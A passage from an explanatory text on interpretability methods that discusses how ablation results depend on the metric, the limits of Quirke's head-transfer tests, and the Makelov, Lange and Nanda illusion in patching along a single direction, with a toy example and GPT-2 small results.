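Even evidence that heads are necessary can depend on how the damage is measured. The arithmetic heads in Qwen looked selective by log-probability, since ablating them did 0.364 nats of damage on arithmetic and at most 0.051 on other tasks. When Quirke measured accuracy instead, ablation lowered it by 9.2 points on arithmetic and by 10 points on the worst-affected other task, mostly clock times.

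Quirke's results don't establish that no head carries a computation that can be moved. He ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with 25 prompts of each type. His check that the method can detect a movable computation also gave a mixed result. Adding a known function vector to Qwen raised success from 26.7 to 80 per cent on prompts that left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The head patches had to overcome the same kind of instruction. They may have failed because the heads don't carry the operation, or because the instruction elsewhere in the prompt outweighed them.

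### Patching along a single direction

A researcher may replace only the component of a head's output along a chosen direction, rather than the whole output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that this seemingly more precise test of what the direction represents can succeed for the wrong reason.

Their simplest example has an input x, either 1 or −1, and three hidden units with the values (x, x, 0). The output is the first unit plus twice the third, so it equals x. The second unit carries x, but the output doesn't depend on it. Changing the third unit would change the output, but its value is always zero.

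The direction (0, 1, 1) has no component along the first unit, which carries the answer. Patching along this direction from x = −1 into x = 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1) and flips the output from 1 to −1, just as changing the first unit would. The output flips because the patch uses the difference in the second unit, which the output doesn't read, to activate the third unit, which is otherwise inactive. Replacing the second and third units in full gives (1, −1, 0) and leaves the output at 1.

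The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small's name task. They searched for a direction in one MLP that would make the model choose the wrong name. Patching along it lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 1.3 logits, while patching the MLP's entire activation raised the preference by about 0.4. A similar search in an MLP with random weights found a direction with an even larger effect, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP normally does.

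Whether to call this an illusion is partly a matter of judgement. The patch changed the answer in the predicted way, so one can fairly argue that it worked if the aim is to control the model. But it is misleading as evidence of which components the model normally uses, because it relies on a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts.

Patching along a head's own class difference Δ_h largely avoids this problem. It moves the head's average output from one class mean to the other, so on average it adds nothing the head doesn't already write. In the example, the class difference is (2, 2, 0), and patching along it gives (−1, −1, 0), the correct values for x = −1.

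Patching every head along the shared probe direction d is riskier. It changes head h's output by (Δ_h · d̂) d̂ on average, so

change in M ≈ (Δ_h · d̂)(g · d̂)

The second factor is the same for all heads that write at the same point in the model, so the effects are proportional to the projection scores and the test will reproduce the ranking even if the ranking is contaminated. If the model responds only to u, patching head B along d changes M by 1.05, although head B writes only 0.2 along u. Patching either of the other two heads changes M by less than 0.4. Replacing each head's whole output reveals the error, because this changes M by 1.0 for head A, 0.2 for head B and 0.6 for head C.
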